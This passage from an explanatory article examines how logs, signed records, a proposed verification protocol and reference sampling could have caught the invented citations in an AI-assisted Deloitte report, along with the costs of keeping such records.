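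Some courts penalise lawyers who don't make the required disclosures. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. The court would strike the filings of any lawyer who didn't. In February 2025 the Supreme Court of New South Wales began requiring expert witnesses to get permission before drafting a report with generative AI, and to attach a record of how they used it, including their prompts. Such rules give a named person a reason to check. Lawyers also have opponents who look up their citations, whereas the department relied on an outside academic to do so.

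### Signed, append-only logs

A supplier that keeps its own records could change them once a dispute begins. An append-only log, like the one in which Apple lists its server software, makes such changes detectable. In a simple version, each entry, such as a prompt with its answer, includes the hash of the previous entry, and the supplier signs each hash. If the supplier later rewrites entry 40, the hashes of that entry and every later one change.

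A supplier that holds both the log and the signing key could still change an entry, recalculate the hashes and re-sign the log, so the buyer needs its own copy of the latest hash. If Deloitte had sent the department that hash each Friday, the department could have detected any later change to that week's entries without having seen the original entries. It could not have detected a prompt that staff never logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

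One existing standard for such logs, SCITT, defines a service that registers signed statements and issues receipts for them. It deliberately leaves users to decide what the statements mean, so a receipt for a reference list would not show that anyone had looked up the books.

### A proposal for records that outsiders can challenge

In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (September 2026), Tiltack, Dong and colleagues try to specify what a publication's record has to establish. They are concerned with records that are each genuine but describe different versions. For example, a manager approves a draft, and the approval stays attached after someone changes a sentence.

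Their protocol imposes six obligations:

| Obligation | What the record must establish | Possible effect in Deloitte's case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Required sources exist in a form the checker can authenticate | An invented book would block publication |
| Runs and outputs | Each required computer run has a stated status, with a hash of any finished output | The record would cover the citation job only if the rules listed it |
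| Measurement | The publisher states whether it measured something, did not, or cannot tell | Deloitte could not present a test it had skipped as a result |
| Authorisation | An authorised person approved this exact version | Approval of a draft would not cover citations that staff changed afterwards |
| Displayed text | What readers see matches the approved record | A warning in the approved version could not disappear from the published file |
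| Later history | New entries record challenges, corrections and withdrawals without erasing old ones | The July version would remain on record beside its replacement |

Each check ends in a pass, a failure or "cannot verify". The publisher gets a permit only if every check passes, and can use it once, for the version that was checked. An outsider who disputes a claim can then see which source, run and approval it relied on.

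Tiltack and colleagues first tested the rules on ten simplified computer models. Software explored 110,764 permitted states and found no violations, and 76 deliberately unsafe versions failed as expected. In a later in-house test, several programs gave the expected result in all 183 scored cases. But the team had already used AI to adjust the programs, partly to match a reference version and known outcomes, so the result doesn't show that an independent team would interpret the specification the same way.

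The researchers also built an alternative from existing tools. It lacked three of the protocol's protections at first, but after small repairs it matched the protocol on the tested cases. An organisation might therefore get much of the benefit without adopting a new protocol.

Tiltack and colleagues say that the protocol can't determine whether a claim is true. An authorised person can approve a false statement, people can collude, and a genuine history may omit a recent challenge that somebody withheld. Nobody has yet tested the protocol in ordinary use. It also doesn't require the model version, full prompts, sampling settings or a history of later edits, so much of what is missing from the department's record would still be missing. The researchers themselves can't exactly rerun one of their AI-assisted literature comparisons because they didn't keep the model, prompt and sampling details.

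### What records cost

Prompts can contain a client's confidential documents or personal data, and Deloitte hosts MyAssist in a private cloud partly to keep such information secret. Prompts may also reveal working methods that a consultancy doesn't want competitors to copy. A supplier could give the buyer only hashes and show particular entries to an auditor in a dispute. That would protect the contents, but the buyer couldn't look for problems on its own. Tiltack and colleagues warn that even identifiers and a permanent history can expose sensitive relationships, and their protocol provides no encryption or access control.

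Keeping records also takes time. If a buyer demands the same detail for correcting a comma as for analysing evidence, staff are likely to fill in the form without much thought, and the buyer learns almost nothing from an entry such as "AI output reviewed". A more useful entry would name the person who opened each source and give the page that supports the claim. That takes longer to write, but it is harder to complete without doing the check.

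### Checking the references themselves

Rudge didn't need a model name, a prompt or a log to find the errors, because it is just as easy to check that a book exists when a model wrote the reference as when a person did. Proof of which model had run could not have replaced this check, since the proof could have been valid even if the title was invented.

The department could have found the problem by checking a small sample. If one reference in ten is faulty, checking 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one faulty reference. The actual share was probably higher. When officials later checked the final report, more than a tenth of its first 89 footnotes cited sources they could not find, although this doesn't prove that those sources were invented.

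Checking a reference means reading the source as well as confirming that it exists. Carney's article was real, but someone had to read it to see that it didn't support Deloitte's advice. Replacement references need the same check. Deloitte replaced an invented article on regulating welfare recipients' behaviour with a paper by the same author about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If the new source doesn't support the original sentence, the sentence has to change too.

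The department also couldn't check the code analysis by searching a library. It would have needed programmers to examine the code or repeat the tests, and the logs from its own cloud account would have helped them. Similarly, the insurer can compare the price of a door with a parts catalogue without knowing anything about the AI model, but it has to look at the photographs or send an inspector to find out whether the door needs replacing.
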